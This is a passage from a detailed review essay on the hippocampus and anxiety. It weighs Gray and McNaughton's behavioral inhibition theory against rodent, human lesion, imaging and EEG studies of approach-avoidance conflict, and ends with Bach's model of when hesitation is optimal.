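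The revised theory can explain part of this result because it also includes a role for the perirhinal cortex in conflict. But the result is evidence against the idea that every conflict requires the ventral hippocampus. Silencing CA3 alone does not show whether CA1 contributes to conflicts between objects.

### Switching pathways in the plus maze

Many optogenetic experiments use the elevated plus maze instead of learned cues. In work that Rusconi and colleagues review, Felix-Ortiz and colleagues silenced the connection from the basolateral amygdala, which receives information about threats, to the ventral hippocampus. This increased exploration of the open arms, and activating the connection reduced it. Padilla-Coreano and colleagues also increased exploration by silencing the connection from the ventral hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex.

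These effects depend on which neurons the experimenters target. *Posterior basolateral amygdala to ventral hippocampal CA1 drives approach behaviour* reports the opposite pattern for fibers running from the rear of the basolateral amygdala to ventral CA1. Mice explored the open arms more when light activated these fibers and less when it silenced them. Signals from the amygdala to the hippocampus can therefore make mice either bolder or more cautious.

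In *Ventral Hippocampal Temporoammonic and Schaffer Collateral Pathways*, Kambali et al. found that activating the connection from ventral CA3 to ventral CA1, within the hippocampus, made mice more cautious in the plus maze, an open arena and the Vogel test, while silencing it made them less cautious. Manipulating this connection also changed how much mice froze in response to a place or tone they associated with shock. Manipulating a second connection, from the entorhinal cortex to CA1, affected fear memory but not behavior in the three conflict tests.

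Reviewers gave two reasons, in the published peer reviews, to doubt this apparent separation of fear from anxiety. Before the light came on, mice in one group for the entorhinal connection already spent over 40% of their time in the open arms, compared with less than 20% in the corresponding group for the CA3 connection, so the first group may have had little room to become bolder. One reviewer also argued that freezing in a place where an animal has been shocked may reflect anxiety instead of fear, since the animal has also been there without shock.

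The plus maze is a weak test of conflict because it doesn't measure the desire to explore and the fear of open spaces separately. As Rusconi and colleagues note, an animal may explore less because exploring has become less rewarding. The results for the septum are also inconsistent. According to *The Branching Projection Pattern of Ventral Subicular Cells*, Trent and Menard increased exploration of the open arms by blocking the pathway from the ventral hippocampus to the septum with drugs, whereas Yeates and colleagues saw no change. Yeates's group weakened only one part of the pathway at a time, so the rest may have been enough to keep the rats cautious.

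### What the cells do in the plus maze

A cell that detects conflict should be most active where the rat has to choose, at the center of the maze or the entrance to an open arm. *Firing patterns of ventral hippocampal neurons predict the exploration of anxiogenic locations* describes recordings of 98 neurons in six rats. Some cells fired most at the center and others in the open or closed arms, and the cells' peak firing locations covered the whole maze. The ventral hippocampus therefore carries information about the type of place the rat is in, and about safety as well as danger.

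Some cells in the amygdala show a pattern closer to a conflict signal. *Neurons in the Amygdala with Response-Selectivity for Anxiety* reports that one class of cells in the basolateral amygdala of mice was more active at the center than in the closed arms, and almost silent in the open arms. A cell that responded only to danger should have been most active in the open arms. The authors suggest that height causes fear in the open arms, which would fit Gray and McNaughton's distinction between fear and anxiety, though not their emphasis on the hippocampus.

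Cells farther along the pathway seem to track threat more directly. *A circuit from the ventral subiculum to anterior hypothalamic nucleus GABAergic neurons* reports that, in recordings from 13 mice, the circuit's hypothalamic cells were more active in the open arms than in the closed ones.

### Food behind a robot predator

David Redish's group at the University of Minnesota recorded from the hippocampus while rats decided whether to run past a robot (Calvin, Erickson and colleagues, 2025, *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*). Six rats ran along a track between a nest and a distant feeder, with food at both ends. They had two sessions without the robot, then two in which it stood still, then four in which it sometimes attacked. In the attack sessions, from the sixteenth lap on, the robot had a one in five chance on each lap of screeching and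 surging forward as the rat approached.

After the first attack, the rats waited longer in the nest, paused on the way to the distant feeder and sometimes turned back before they reached it. The robot had not made them pause more when it was new but motionless. By the last two sessions, the rats no longer waited extra time in the nest, but they still paused more than before the attacks.

Many cells in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, so researchers can estimate from their activity which location the hippocampus is representing. As a rat runs, activity in the first part of each theta wave usually represents its current location, and activity in the second part represents places ahead. Just before a rat turned back, activity in the second part represented the robot's location and the point that triggered its attacks more strongly than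 on comparable runs. The hippocampus still represented these places for about half a second after the turn, even though they were now behind the rat.

During pauses, the hippocampus represented both the robot and the feeder more strongly. This is close to the theory, in which two incompatible goals are active while the animal stops. But the cells represented the locations of the food and the threat, and McNaughton and Gray say the hippocampus doesn't need this information. Calvin and colleagues also think other decision systems probably started the pauses. They recorded from the dorsal hippocampus, and Schumacher and colleagues found that inactivating this region didn't change how rats resolved conflict between cues.

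Waiting in the nest involved a different process. After an attack, short bursts of hippocampal activity represented the robot more and the feeder less. Calvin and colleagues traced this to the place cells, many of which had begun to fire around the robot's location, not where the rat had been during the attack. This change would make the bursts represent the robot more often even if the brain was not selecting memories of danger.

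The group gave five other rats the benzodiazepine diazepam before some of the attack sessions. The drug reduced pauses and turns back toward the nest, and lowered theta frequency from about 8 to 6 cycles a second. This extends McNaughton's theta test to animals that face a real conflict. However, diazepam also made rats pause less on the way home, when the robot never attacked, and it didn't reduce the extra waiting in the nest after an attack. If that waiting is passive avoidance, the theory predicts that an anxiolytic will shorten it.

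### The amygdala and the map

LeDoux's view is that the amygdala processes threats while the hippocampus supplies the context. This explains another result with a robot predator better than Gray and McNaughton's theory does. According to *'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, rats with amygdala lesions did not flee from a surging robot, and their place cells kept responding to the same locations. In rats with an intact amygdala, cells that represented places near the robot changed. The hippocampus seems to need the amygdala to learn which places are dangerous as well as to act on that knowledge.

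The amygdala may also influence hesitation itself. *The central amygdala modulates distinctive conflict-like behaviors in a naturalistic foraging task* examines rats that try to take food from a robot called Lobsterbot. It links the central amygdala to behaviors that are not simply approach or avoidance, such as moving back and forth and stretching toward a threat.

LeDoux's account also fits an optogenetic experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, which Rusconi and colleagues review. Activating the connection from the ventral hippocampus to the amygdala weakened mice's memory of a place where they had received shocks, but did not affect how they explored an open arena. Activating the connection from the ventral hippocampus to the lateral hypothalamus made them explore less, so the hippocampus can promote caution by a route other than its direct one to the amygdala.

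This account fits least well with results on the connection from CA3 to the septum. Weakening that connection changed how rats responded to the combined cue but not to the shock cue alone. If the hippocampus mainly supplied the context for a threat, losing part of its output should also have made the shock arm less frightening.

The spatial-map account, in which hippocampal lesions impair memory for places, better explains why silencing the ventral hippocampus did not affect conflict between objects, since an animal can recognize an object without a map. It also explains the place cells in the robot experiment more directly, because a useful map should include the positions of both food and predators.

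But a lost map would not explain why rats with a weakened connection from CA3 approached the combined cue more, even though they remembered all the cues and noticed a new arm. It also would not explain why inactivating ventral CA3 and inactivating ventral CA1 had opposite effects, one biasing rats toward approach and the other toward avoidance, since poor memory should just make choices less consistent. And if the loss of a map were responsible, inactivating the dorsal hippocampus, which contributes more to spatial memory, should have had a larger effect, yet it had no effect on the conflict.

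### Detection or bias?

*Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* lists three proposals for what the ventral hippocampus does in conflict. It may inhibit behavior when it detects conflict, represent the threat, or suppress the representation of reward. Under all three, rats should approach more when experimenters silence this region. Yeates and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether approach became stronger or avoidance became weaker.

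Even an effect that appears only in conflict doesn't prove that the hippocampus detects conflict. Suppose, in invented units, that sugar produces an approach tendency of 10, shock produces an avoidance tendency of 8, and a pathway always adds 2 to avoidance. The net tendency to approach is:

| Cue | Pathway working | Pathway silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar alone | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Shock alone | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 8 = −8 |
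| Both | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Silencing the pathway changes the net tendency by 2 in every case, but only the rat that faces both cues changes its choice. A constant bias could therefore look like a special response to conflict. The data provide some evidence against this explanation. In the rats with a weakened connection from CA3, and in their controls, avoidance of the shock arm was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.04), so a constant bias could probably have produced a visible difference between the groups. No difference was found, which suggests that the pathway matters more when both cues are present. However, with groups of only 11 and 10 rats, this is weak evidence that no difference exists.

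The evidence that the hippocampus detects conflict would be much stronger if cells in the ventral hippocampus responded to the sugar and shock cues together but not to either one alone. The plus maze can't test this because it never presents its attraction and its threat separately, and the robot experiment recorded from the dorsal hippocampus. The rodent experiments therefore support a bias toward avoidance during conflict, at least through the connection from CA3 to the septum, but they do not establish that the hippocampus detects the conflict. The bias also doesn't extend to the whole ventral hippocampus, since CA1's connection to the accumbens appears to favor approach.

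## What happens in people who face a conflict?

People with hippocampal damage take more risks than healthy people when reward and threat coincide, much as rats do when researchers weaken the connection from ventral CA3 to the septum. Brain scans and electrical recordings in people also implicate the hippocampus, but they often don't show whether it responds to conflict or simply to danger.

### Tokens and a sleeping predator

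In *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014) modeled a computer game on the rodent tests. Players move around a grid to collect tokens worth money while a predator sleeps in one corner. If the predator wakes and catches them, they lose every token from that round. The opposite corner is safe. A colored frame shows which of three predators is present, and players learn from experience that the predators' chances of catching them are 20%, 50% and 80%.

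In three experiments with 24, 25 and 19 healthy volunteers, players were more cautious when the predator was more dangerous. They kept farther away from it, spent more time in the safe corner and collected tokens more slowly. These differences grew as a round went on and the players had more tokens to lose.

The 19 volunteers in the third experiment played in a brain scanner that measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The signal in the left anterior hippocampus, the human counterpart of the ventral hippocampus in rodents, rose steadily with the level of threat. Bach and colleagues found this rise after removing the effects of the player's position, speed and distance from the predator. Players who thought the predators were more dangerous also had a stronger signal.

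The game varied the threat but not the value of a token, so the scans can't distinguish a response to conflict from a response to threat. Suppose, in invented units, that the tokens produce an approach tendency of 6 and the three predators produce avoidance tendencies of 2, 6 and 10. Conflict is then greatest with the middle predator, because the two tendencies are equal. If the avoidance tendencies are only 2, 4 and 6, conflict is greatest with the most dangerous predator, and a conflict signal would rise steadily with threat, as a threat signal would.

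The hippocampal signal is unlikely to come only from navigating the grid. Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, used a gambling conflict task that controlled for spatial processing and still found signals in the anterior hippocampus. But imaging studies of conflict have implicated widely different brain areas. Zorowitz, Rockhill and colleagues (2019), in *The Neural Basis of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, point out that most of these studies ignored differences in people's preferences, even though the same offer may create strong conflict in one person and hardly any in another.

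### Patients with a damaged hippocampus

Bach and colleagues also compared seven people with epilepsy and hippocampal sclerosis (scarring of the hippocampus) with 12 healthy people. The patients spent less time in the safe corner, and the difference in caution between the groups grew as each round went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients 96% of the time and the healthy players 72% of the time. The patients moved and collected tokens at normal speeds, and on average they judged the predators to be about as dangerous as the healthy players did.

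However, all the patients were taking epilepsy drugs, which might also have reduced their anxiety. Amygdala damage too slight to show on a scan could have contributed.

*Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing* describes a task that needs no navigation. Eight patients with hippocampal damage, caused in seven of them by autoimmune inflammation of the brain, took part with 25 healthy people. Participants first learned which pictures earned points and which lost points when approached. After 120 trials, the patients knew the pictures as well as the healthy participants did. Everyone then saw the pictures in pairs. Both groups approached nearly all the pairs of good pictures and avoided nearly all the pairs of bad ones. When a pair contained one good and one bad picture, the patients' approach rate was 19 percentage points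 higher than that of the healthy participants.

The study analyzed the choices and how long they took using a drift diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches the limit for either approach or avoidance. With mixed pairs, the evidence moved quickly toward avoidance in healthy people but hardly moved in either direction in the patients. The patients' limits were also closer together, so they needed less evidence to decide, and their starting point was nearer to approach.

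Weaker negative bias would explain why the patients' evidence didn't move toward avoidance. Their narrower limits fit the idea that the hippocampus makes a person hold back before choosing. The response times support this idea less strongly. Healthy people took about 0.4 seconds longer than the patients on mixed pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A constant push toward approach could also produce these choices, as it could in the rat experiments. With unmixed pairs, both groups were already near 0% or 100% approach, so a small push would have been hard to see. The model's results weigh somewhat against this explanation. A constant push would have made the patients' evidence move more toward approach with unmixed pairs, but it moved slightly less than healthy people's, if anything. However, the model used a single starting point for all pairs, so the patients seem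 to have had a general bias toward approach as well as a specific problem with mixed pairs.

Bach's group later separated the decision to approach from the speeds of approach and retreat. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* describes a game in which players wait in a safe square and decide whether to step out each time a token appears. Healthy players step out less often when they have more tokens to lose, and they return faster when the danger is greater.

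One man with damage confined to the hippocampus on both sides became less cautious than any of his nine controls as the stakes rose. With two tokens or fewer at risk, he behaved normally, so he had probably understood the game. He also returned to safety at a normal speed. A woman with damage largely confined to the amygdala on both sides made normal decisions about when to step out, but returned to safety more slowly than 90% of her controls. As a group, three patients with damage to both structures on one side showed both changes.

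This fits Gray and McNaughton's view that the hippocampus matters for the decision to approach. If the hippocampus mainly represented the threat, damage to it should also have slowed the man's return to safety. But the earlier scans had shown hippocampal activity rising with threat, and Bach's group has not yet reconciled the two results. The difference between the effects of hippocampal and amygdala damage also depends heavily on two individuals. In the original token game, the woman with amygdala damage had shown the same lack of caution as patients with hippocampal damage, perhaps because that game did not separate going out from coming back.

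### Between two pursuers

The revised theory predicts that being caught between two dangers should activate the behavioral inhibition system, while simply being chased should activate the fight-flight-freeze system. Perkins, Strawbridge and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a neuroscience-based theory of personality*, tested this with the Joystick Operated Runway Task, which is based on a set of tests that measure how mice defend themselves. Participants squeeze a joystick to keep a green dot ahead of a red dot that chases it along a runway. On conflict trials, a second red dot travels in front of the green one, so participants have to escape the first red dot without running into the second. On half of the trials of each type, participants get an electric shock if the green dot touches a red one.

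In scans of 24 healthy people, the anterior hippocampus was more active during conflict than during pursuit. In pursuit with a risk of shock, midbrain activity was highest on trials when the red dot came closest. This relationship was weaker in conflict. The midbrain region included the periaqueductal gray, which controls panicky escape in Gray and McNaughton's theory.

Hippocampal activity during conflict was lower when there was a risk of shock, although the risk should have made the conflict more intense. Perkins and colleagues suggest that severe threat may switch off the behavioral inhibition system so that the person can flee. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the shocks used, which participants had chosen as annoying but not painful. The risk of shock also had no overall effect on brain activity across pursuit and conflict.

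The contrast between brain areas is also unclear, because average activity in the midbrain and amygdala followed a pattern similar to that in the hippocampus, with the highest activity during conflict without shock. Pursuit differed only in how strongly midbrain activity changed with the closeness of the threat. The study was a small pilot, so the result needs replication.

Earlier experiments with the task tested lorazepam, a benzodiazepine. Perkins and colleagues treat moving back and forth between the two red dots as risk assessment. They report that lorazepam changed how much people did this, but only in those with low trait anxiety (trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious). In a 2013 experiment, the drug also made people who were more fearful of injury flee less intensely on simple pursuit trials, while it made less fearful people flee more intensely.

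The theory predicts that an anxiolytic will leave simple flight unchanged. To explain why this prediction failed, Perkins and colleagues suggest that anyone who volunteers for electric shocks is already approaching a threat, so the whole experiment involves conflict. They acknowledge the danger of explaining a failed prediction afterward. Repeating the pursuit trials in an experiment with no shocks could test their explanation. If lorazepam still changed how people fled, volunteering for shocks could not be the reason.

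Lorazepam has had more consistent effects in other human tests of conflict. Rusconi and colleagues describe a study by Korn and colleagues in which people who took a single dose became less cautious in the token game as their possible losses grew. In another experiment, participants walked on a wooden maze that appeared, in virtual reality, to stand on a rocky mountain surrounded by water. They avoided the open arms less on lorazepam and more on yohimbine, a drug that provokes anxiety. Both results match what anxiolytics do in rodents. Repeating the experiments with buspirone would help rule out the side effects of benzodiazepines as an explanation.

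### Theta during approach

Doctors sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy before surgery, which lets researchers record theta directly from the hippocampus. *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans* describes 20 such patients who played a game like Pac-Man, in which they approached rewards at the risk of attack by a ghost. Theta power rose during approach and fell during avoidance in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two areas of the frontal cortex. Theta in these areas also became more closely coupled with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. When an attack was imminent, high-frequency activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex rose instead.

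These results fit the theory's distinction between entering danger and leaving it, but they do not show that theta signals conflict, because a player who approaches is also moving through the game and expecting a reward. The study compared approach with avoidance, but a test of the theory would compare approaching a reward under threat with approaching an equal reward in safety.

Stronger coupling between the areas also correlated with longer periods of approach. This doesn't quite fit the theory, because a signal that strengthens avoidance should shorten approach. But a player who keeps approaching also stays in conflict longer, so the coupling might be a response to the conflict rather than a cause of the approach.

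### A scalp measure of goal conflict

Electrodes inside the brain are not practical for most people, so McNaughton's group looked for a sign of the system in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. *Development of a Theoretically-Derived Human Anxiety Syndrome Biomarker* (McNaughton, 2014) bases this approach on evidence from rats. When a rat assesses a risk, slow waves in its frontal cortex synchronize with theta in the hippocampus. A similar rhythm over the frontal cortex in people might therefore reflect the hippocampus's output. It might even be more informative than a recording from the hippocampus itself, which also produces theta when it is only checking for conflict.

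McNaughton's group first used money to create conflict. Neo and McNaughton held a possible gain constant and varied a possible loss. Theta at a right frontal electrode was higher when gain and loss were equal than when either was larger. Shadli and colleagues explain that this worked because the participants were students looking for paid work, who cared about small sums. A typical patient might not care about them. The group therefore switched to the stop-signal task, in which people want to do well even without payment.

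In this task, participants click a mouse as fast as they can to show which way an arrow points. On a quarter of trials, a tone soon after the arrow signals them not to click. They can usually stop if the tone comes early, but not if it comes late. The computer adjusts an intermediate delay so that they stop about half the time. In McNaughton's account, the tendencies to go and to stop are equally strong at that delay, so conflict is highest.

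The measure that the group developed is called goal-conflict-specific rhythmicity. It uses power, or the strength of the brain waves, between 4 and 12 cycles a second. The range is wider than the usual definition of theta in human EEG, but matches the range of hippocampal theta in rats. For each delay, researchers take the power after the tone and subtract the power at the same moment in a nearby trial without a tone. If *E*, *M* and *L* are these differences for the early, middle and late tones, then:

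goal-conflict-specific rhythmicity = *M* − (*E* + *L*) / 2

The stopping rates below come from 45 people whom Shadli and colleagues studied, but the power values are invented.

| Tone | Successful stops | Power with tone | Power without tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 5.0 | 4.8 | *E* = 0.2 |
| Middle | 51% | 5.6 | 4.9 | *M* = 0.7 |
| Late | 10% | 5.4 | 5.0 | *L* = 0.4 |

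The result is 0.7 − (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. Subtracting the trials without a tone removes activity that comes from preparing to click. Subtracting the average for the early and late tones removes anything that changes steadily with the delay. For example, if the three differences were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the result would be zero.

This method doesn't remove every effect of delay. If the differences were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the result would be 0.1, even though activity leveled off rather than peaking at the middle delay. Researchers therefore need to report the three differences as well as the final score.

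Failure to stop is a less likely source of a positive score. In the table, people fail on 49% of the middle tones and on an average of 60% of the early and late ones, so if failure increased power in proportion to how often it occurred, it would lower the score. Uncertainty is harder to exclude, because the outcome is also least predictable for the middle tone.

### Drugs, patients and sources

The best evidence that the measure is related to anxiety comes from drug studies. *An improved human anxiety process biomarker* reports that three classes of anxiolytic affect it, and McNaughton identifies the drugs as buspirone, the benzodiazepine triazolam and pregabalin, which acts on calcium channels. These drugs are so different that an effect they share is unlikely to be a side effect, as with theta in rats. In an earlier version of the task, benzodiazepines and buspirone lowered the measure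 without changing how well people stopped.

The drugs affect the measure after a single dose, long before they relieve anxiety disorders. McNaughton suggests that the measure reflects a process that keeps a disorder going, but it might also reflect an immediate effect of the drugs that doesn't make patients better.

Among people with anxiety disorders, the measure is high in some but not all patients with each of several diagnoses. Shadli and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a biological type of anxiety that current diagnoses don't identify. Their interpretation would be stronger if patients with high scores responded better to particular drugs.

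Shadli, Donegan and colleagues (2024), in *Is lack of goal-conflict-specific rhythmicity a biomarker for treatment resistance*, found that patients with generalized anxiety disorder who had responded to treatment had high positive scores, while those whose anxiety had resisted treatment had negative scores. Researchers would have to measure the score before treatment begins to show that it can predict who will benefit from a drug. The negative scores also need an explanation, because a person whose system responds weakly to conflict should score near zero, whereas a negative score means less power at the middle delay than at the other two.

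In their 2025 study, Shadli and colleagues estimated where in the brain the activity arises. They reanalyzed 32-channel scalp recordings from 49 people and recorded 18 others with 128 channels. They excluded four people from the first group because of noisy recordings and two from the second who hadn't finished the task. For each group, they analyzed the first and third of three blocks of trials.

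One of the stopping areas, the right inferior frontal gyrus, was active in all four analyses, though only weakly in three. The medial frontal gyrus, near the midline, was more strongly active in the first block of both experiments but not in the third. The consistent right frontal result is encouraging, but estimates of this kind are uncertain because different patterns of brain activity can produce similar patterns on the scalp.

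Shadli and colleagues suggest that the source moves because people stop faster at the start and use a quicker, more medial circuit. But in their own data, people stopped more slowly in the first block, when the medial area was most active. Average stopping times fell from 230 to 217 milliseconds between the first and third blocks in one experiment, and from 234 to 216 in the other. The source may still depend on how people approach the task, but these times don't support the proposed explanation.

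### Does the measure reflect the hippocampus?

The stop-signal task contains no threat, which seems odd for a measure of anxiety. McNaughton acknowledges this but considers it an advantage, because a real threat could also activate the systems for fear and panic. This is consistent with the revised theory, in which two rewards can conflict, but the theory requires both goals to be strong. Participants in the task receive only smiling or frowning faces as feedback, so McNaughton's group has to assume that wanting to perform well is a strong enough motive.

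It is also unclear whether going and stopping are conflicting goals or just conflicting movements, and the theory assigns conflicts between movements to other circuits. McNaughton proposes that the behavioral inhibition system is too slow to affect stopping in this task but should help in the go/no-go task, a slower test in which a signal tells people whether to respond. The patients with hippocampal damage who approached mixed pairs of pictures made no more errors than healthy people on a go/no-go task. They also performed normally on the Stroop task, where people name the color of a word's letters and ignore the color the word spells. These results suggest that the hippocampus isn't needed for every kind of response conflict. The go/no-go result is only weak evidence against McNaughton's proposal, though, because errors were rare in both groups.

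Another problem is that scalp electrodes can't record the hippocampus. *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models* argues that frontal theta can stand in for hippocampal theta because the two synchronize in rats during risk assessment. They also synchronize when an animal detects something new, so synchrony isn't specific to conflict. The frontal cortex can also produce its own theta, and a scalp recording doesn't show where the rhythm started.

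A more direct test would give the stop-signal task to patients with electrodes in both the hippocampus and the frontal cortex, like those who played the Pac-Man game. Researchers could see whether theta in the two areas becomes more closely coupled at the middle delay, and whether the hippocampus leads. Recordings with and without buspirone would show whether an anxiolytic weakens that coupling.

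Most of the work on the measure comes from McNaughton and his collaborators. Lockhart, Moore and colleagues (2019), an independent group at the University of Portsmouth, gave the same version of the stop-signal task to 34 people. In *Increases in theta CSD power and coherence during a calibrated stop-signal task*, they confirmed that theta power rises when conflict is high. But the rise was limited to the middle of the front and top of the head, so they did not replicate the right frontal measure. They also found that activity at different scalp sites became more closely coordinated.

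*Midfrontal conflict theta and parietal P300 are linked to a latent factor*, a study of disorders that involve impulsive or disruptive behavior, also used a midline electrode, because a preliminary analysis had found that midline theta was more closely related to these disorders than the right frontal measure was. Choosing the site this way was reasonable for that study, but it could exaggerate the relationship between theta and the disorders, and it doesn't show which site better measures conflict.

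Many other tasks also increase theta at the midline. *Beyond uniformity* describes this increase as a general sign that the brain has detected conflict and needs more control, including in simple tasks where one response competes with another. Levy, Enisman and colleagues (2023), in *Midfrontal theta as an index of conflict strength*, found that midline theta also differs between choices among attractive options and choices among unattractive ones. General cognitive control could therefore explain a peak at the middle delay without involving the hippocampus or anxiety.

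McNaughton's group replies, in *Right frontal anxiolytic-sensitive EEG ‘theta’ rhythm in the stop-signal task*, that midline theta is a different response. Much of the research on midline theta concerns what happens after an error rather than before a choice, and the drug studies used alcohol or lorazepam instead of buspirone. One type of midline theta increases when people take anxiolytics. This reply is less convincing for the Portsmouth result, which came from the group's own task. The midline version of the measure also responds to anxiolytics, so drug sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish it from the right frontal version.

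The measure's instability makes these disagreements harder to settle. Shadli and colleagues report that it can change from one block of trials to the next, and that a relaxation test beforehand can eliminate it. They consider it suitable for comparing groups but not for diagnosing individuals. They are developing escape games with virtual predators, which would let them control the strength of the competing motives. They have preliminary signs of the same rhythm in these games but still need to show that anxiolytics reduce it.

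## When is it a good decision to hesitate?

An animal that stops in front of food risks losing it. McNaughton and Gray assume that stopping is worth the risk because the animal gathers information before it goes on. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, gives a reason to hesitate even if the animal learns nothing by waiting. If threats tend to appear where and when rewards do, danger peaks just after a reward appears, so an animal that waits a moment avoids some of the danger.

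### Waiting for danger to pass

Bach's model describes a rat that can collect a food pellet for a limited time and sometimes gets a shock with it. The rat has to decide whether to go and, if so, how long to wait first. If it waits for a time *t*, then:

expected outcome = *f*(*t*) × *G* − *h*(*t*) × *L*

Here *G* is the value of the food, *L* is the size of the loss, *f*(*t*) is the chance that the food is still there, and *h*(*t*) is the chance of harm. The best delay maximizes this total.

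The model makes nine assumptions. Six of them simplify the problem:

- the values of the food and the shock stay the same during a trial
- gains and losses simply add up
- the rat knows these values and how quickly the food tends to disappear
- it moves exactly as it intends
- it decides whether and when to go before the food appears
- the time it spends at the food doesn't depend on when it set off

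The other three conditions make waiting worthwhile. First, the chance of harm is highest when the food appears and decreases afterward. Second, the expected gain also decreases over time. Third, the expected loss at some point falls faster than the expected gain, and later falls more slowly. In nature, this could happen if a predator notices food that attracts its prey, watches the food for a while and then loses interest.

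If the threat is constant and unrelated to the reward, hesitation has no value. Suppose a predator wakes at random, at an average rate of λ times a second, and catches any animal outside its safe place. An animal that spends Δ*t* seconds outside has this chance of being caught:

*p* = 1 − exp(−λΔ*t*)

With λ = 2.2314 per second, *p* is 0.20 for 0.1 second outside and 0.36 for 0.2 second. The formula doesn't include the time the animal waits before leaving, so waiting doesn't make the trip any safer and only gives the food more time to disappear.

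An example with invented numbers compares the two cases. The food is worth 1, and the chance that it is still there after *t* seconds is exp(−0.8*t*). In the first environment, the chance of harm is 0.5 × exp(−4*t*), so it starts at 50% and falls quickly. In the second, it is always 20%. Setting the slope of the expected outcome to zero gives a best delay of ln(2.5*L*) / 3.2 seconds in the first environment, where *L* is the loss from harm in the same units as the food's value.

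| Loss *L* | Best delay when threat falls | Falling threat: go at once | Falling threat: wait | Constant threat: go at once | Constant threat: wait equally long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 s | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 s | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.63 s | −0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

When the threat falls over time, a larger possible loss or a higher overall chance of harm makes a longer delay worthwhile. When the threat is constant, the best delay is zero regardless of either factor. How long people delay can therefore suggest which kind of environment they think they are in.

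Bach says that it is better to hesitate whenever the threat has a shorter half-life than the reward. The example shows that the loss must also be large enough. If *L* is 0.3, the rat should go at once even though the threat fades about five times as fast as the food, because waiting reduces the expected loss too little to make up for the risk of missing the food. The last assumption rules out this case.

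### People hesitate when they should not

Bach tested the model with a computer game in which a predator woke up at a constant rate, so players should have collected each token as fast as they could. A token stayed on the screen for an average of 1.25 seconds, and each extra 0.1 second of delay reduced the remaining chance of getting it by about 8%. But in four experiments with 20, 21, 22 and 20 people, players waited longer when the predator was more dangerous and when they had more tokens to lose, as if they expected the threat to fall.

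Waiting longer didn't make players more accurate in the first experiment, where they moved in the correct direction 97.2% of the time. An extra 100 milliseconds of waiting shortened their return to safety by only 0.9 milliseconds. Another experiment replaced the predator with bursts of static that could wipe out the tokens while players moved a virtual lever. The average delay was shorter, at 501 milliseconds instead of 576, but it still grew with the danger and the possible loss. In a joystick version, players hesitated before they started to move, but a more dangerous predator didn't slow them down once they had started.

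Bach concludes that neither risk assessment nor the difficulty of the decision explains the delay. The argument against risk assessment is strong, since players had nothing to learn by waiting. The argument against difficulty is weaker because, although players could have decided whether to go before a token appeared, some may have put off the decision until they saw it.

Bach also worked backward from the delays to the beliefs that would make them optimal. The delays would be optimal if players believed that the threat fell after a token appeared, and the curve of this decline was similar in most of the experiments. This shows that a plausible belief could explain the delays, but not that players held it. Danger and possible loss affected the delay differently in people with higher trait anxiety, although their average delay was not longer. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* interprets this to mean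 that anxious people differ in how much threat they expect.

It is also unclear how often threat changes this rapidly in nature. The field research that Bach cites, on populations of small mammals and on nesting birds, supports a general connection between food and danger from predators, but the model depends on a threat that fades within seconds of a particular reward appearing.

### When hesitation is dangerous

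Even if hesitation is often useful in nature, the player may not be choosing it for that reason. It could be a fixed reflex that evolution favored because it usually worked. Psychologists call such a response Pavlovian, because certain signals trigger it whatever its consequences, whereas an instrumental response is one the individual selects for its consequences. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, Bach (2016) tried to test which kind hesitation is by making it dangerous.

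The 38 participants each played 270 rounds, in six blocks of 45, with up to six tokens in a round. One group started each trial in a safe place. The other started one square outside it, closer to the predator. Barriers held all the players in place and protected them, then disappeared at a random moment. The predator could then catch exposed players who hesitated, so they had to either grab the token or retreat.

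Because these players would be outside for longer, Bach made their predators wake at one-sixth of the usual rate. The middle predator therefore had a 20% chance of catching them in 0.6 second, the same chance it had in 0.1 second with the other group.

Exposed players approached tokens about 150 milliseconds sooner than players who started safe. The danger of the predator also had less effect on their delay. Both groups sped up between the first two blocks, but by very different amounts:

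| Starting place | First block | Second block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 515 ms | 507 ms | −8 ms |
| Exposed | 404 ms | 358 ms | −46 ms |

The change with practice is better evidence of learning than the overall difference between the groups. A reflex triggered by the starting place could make exposed players faster from the beginning, but it wouldn't explain a change between blocks, because the starting place stayed the same. General practice doesn't explain the change either, because both groups had the same amount. The exposed players had experienced what happened when they hesitated, which suggests they adjusted their delay to its consequences.

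The experiment doesn't rule out a reflex. The three predators caught players who started safe on 8%, 18% and 25% of their approaches, but caught exposed players on 5%, 10% and 17%. Bach takes the lower rates as a sign that the exposed players had adapted. But a reflex that weakens when the danger turns out to be lower could also produce a shorter delay that shrinks with experience. Repeating the experiment with equal catch rates would help distinguish the two explanations. Exposed players also continued to wait longer when the predator was more dangerous, so learning had not removed the hesitation entirely.

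Other evidence suggests that hesitation is partly reflexive. In *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, people under threat of an electric shock responded more slowly when they had to act to avoid a punishment. Slowing down didn't help them, which fits a Pavlovian tendency to hold back from anything connected with punishment.

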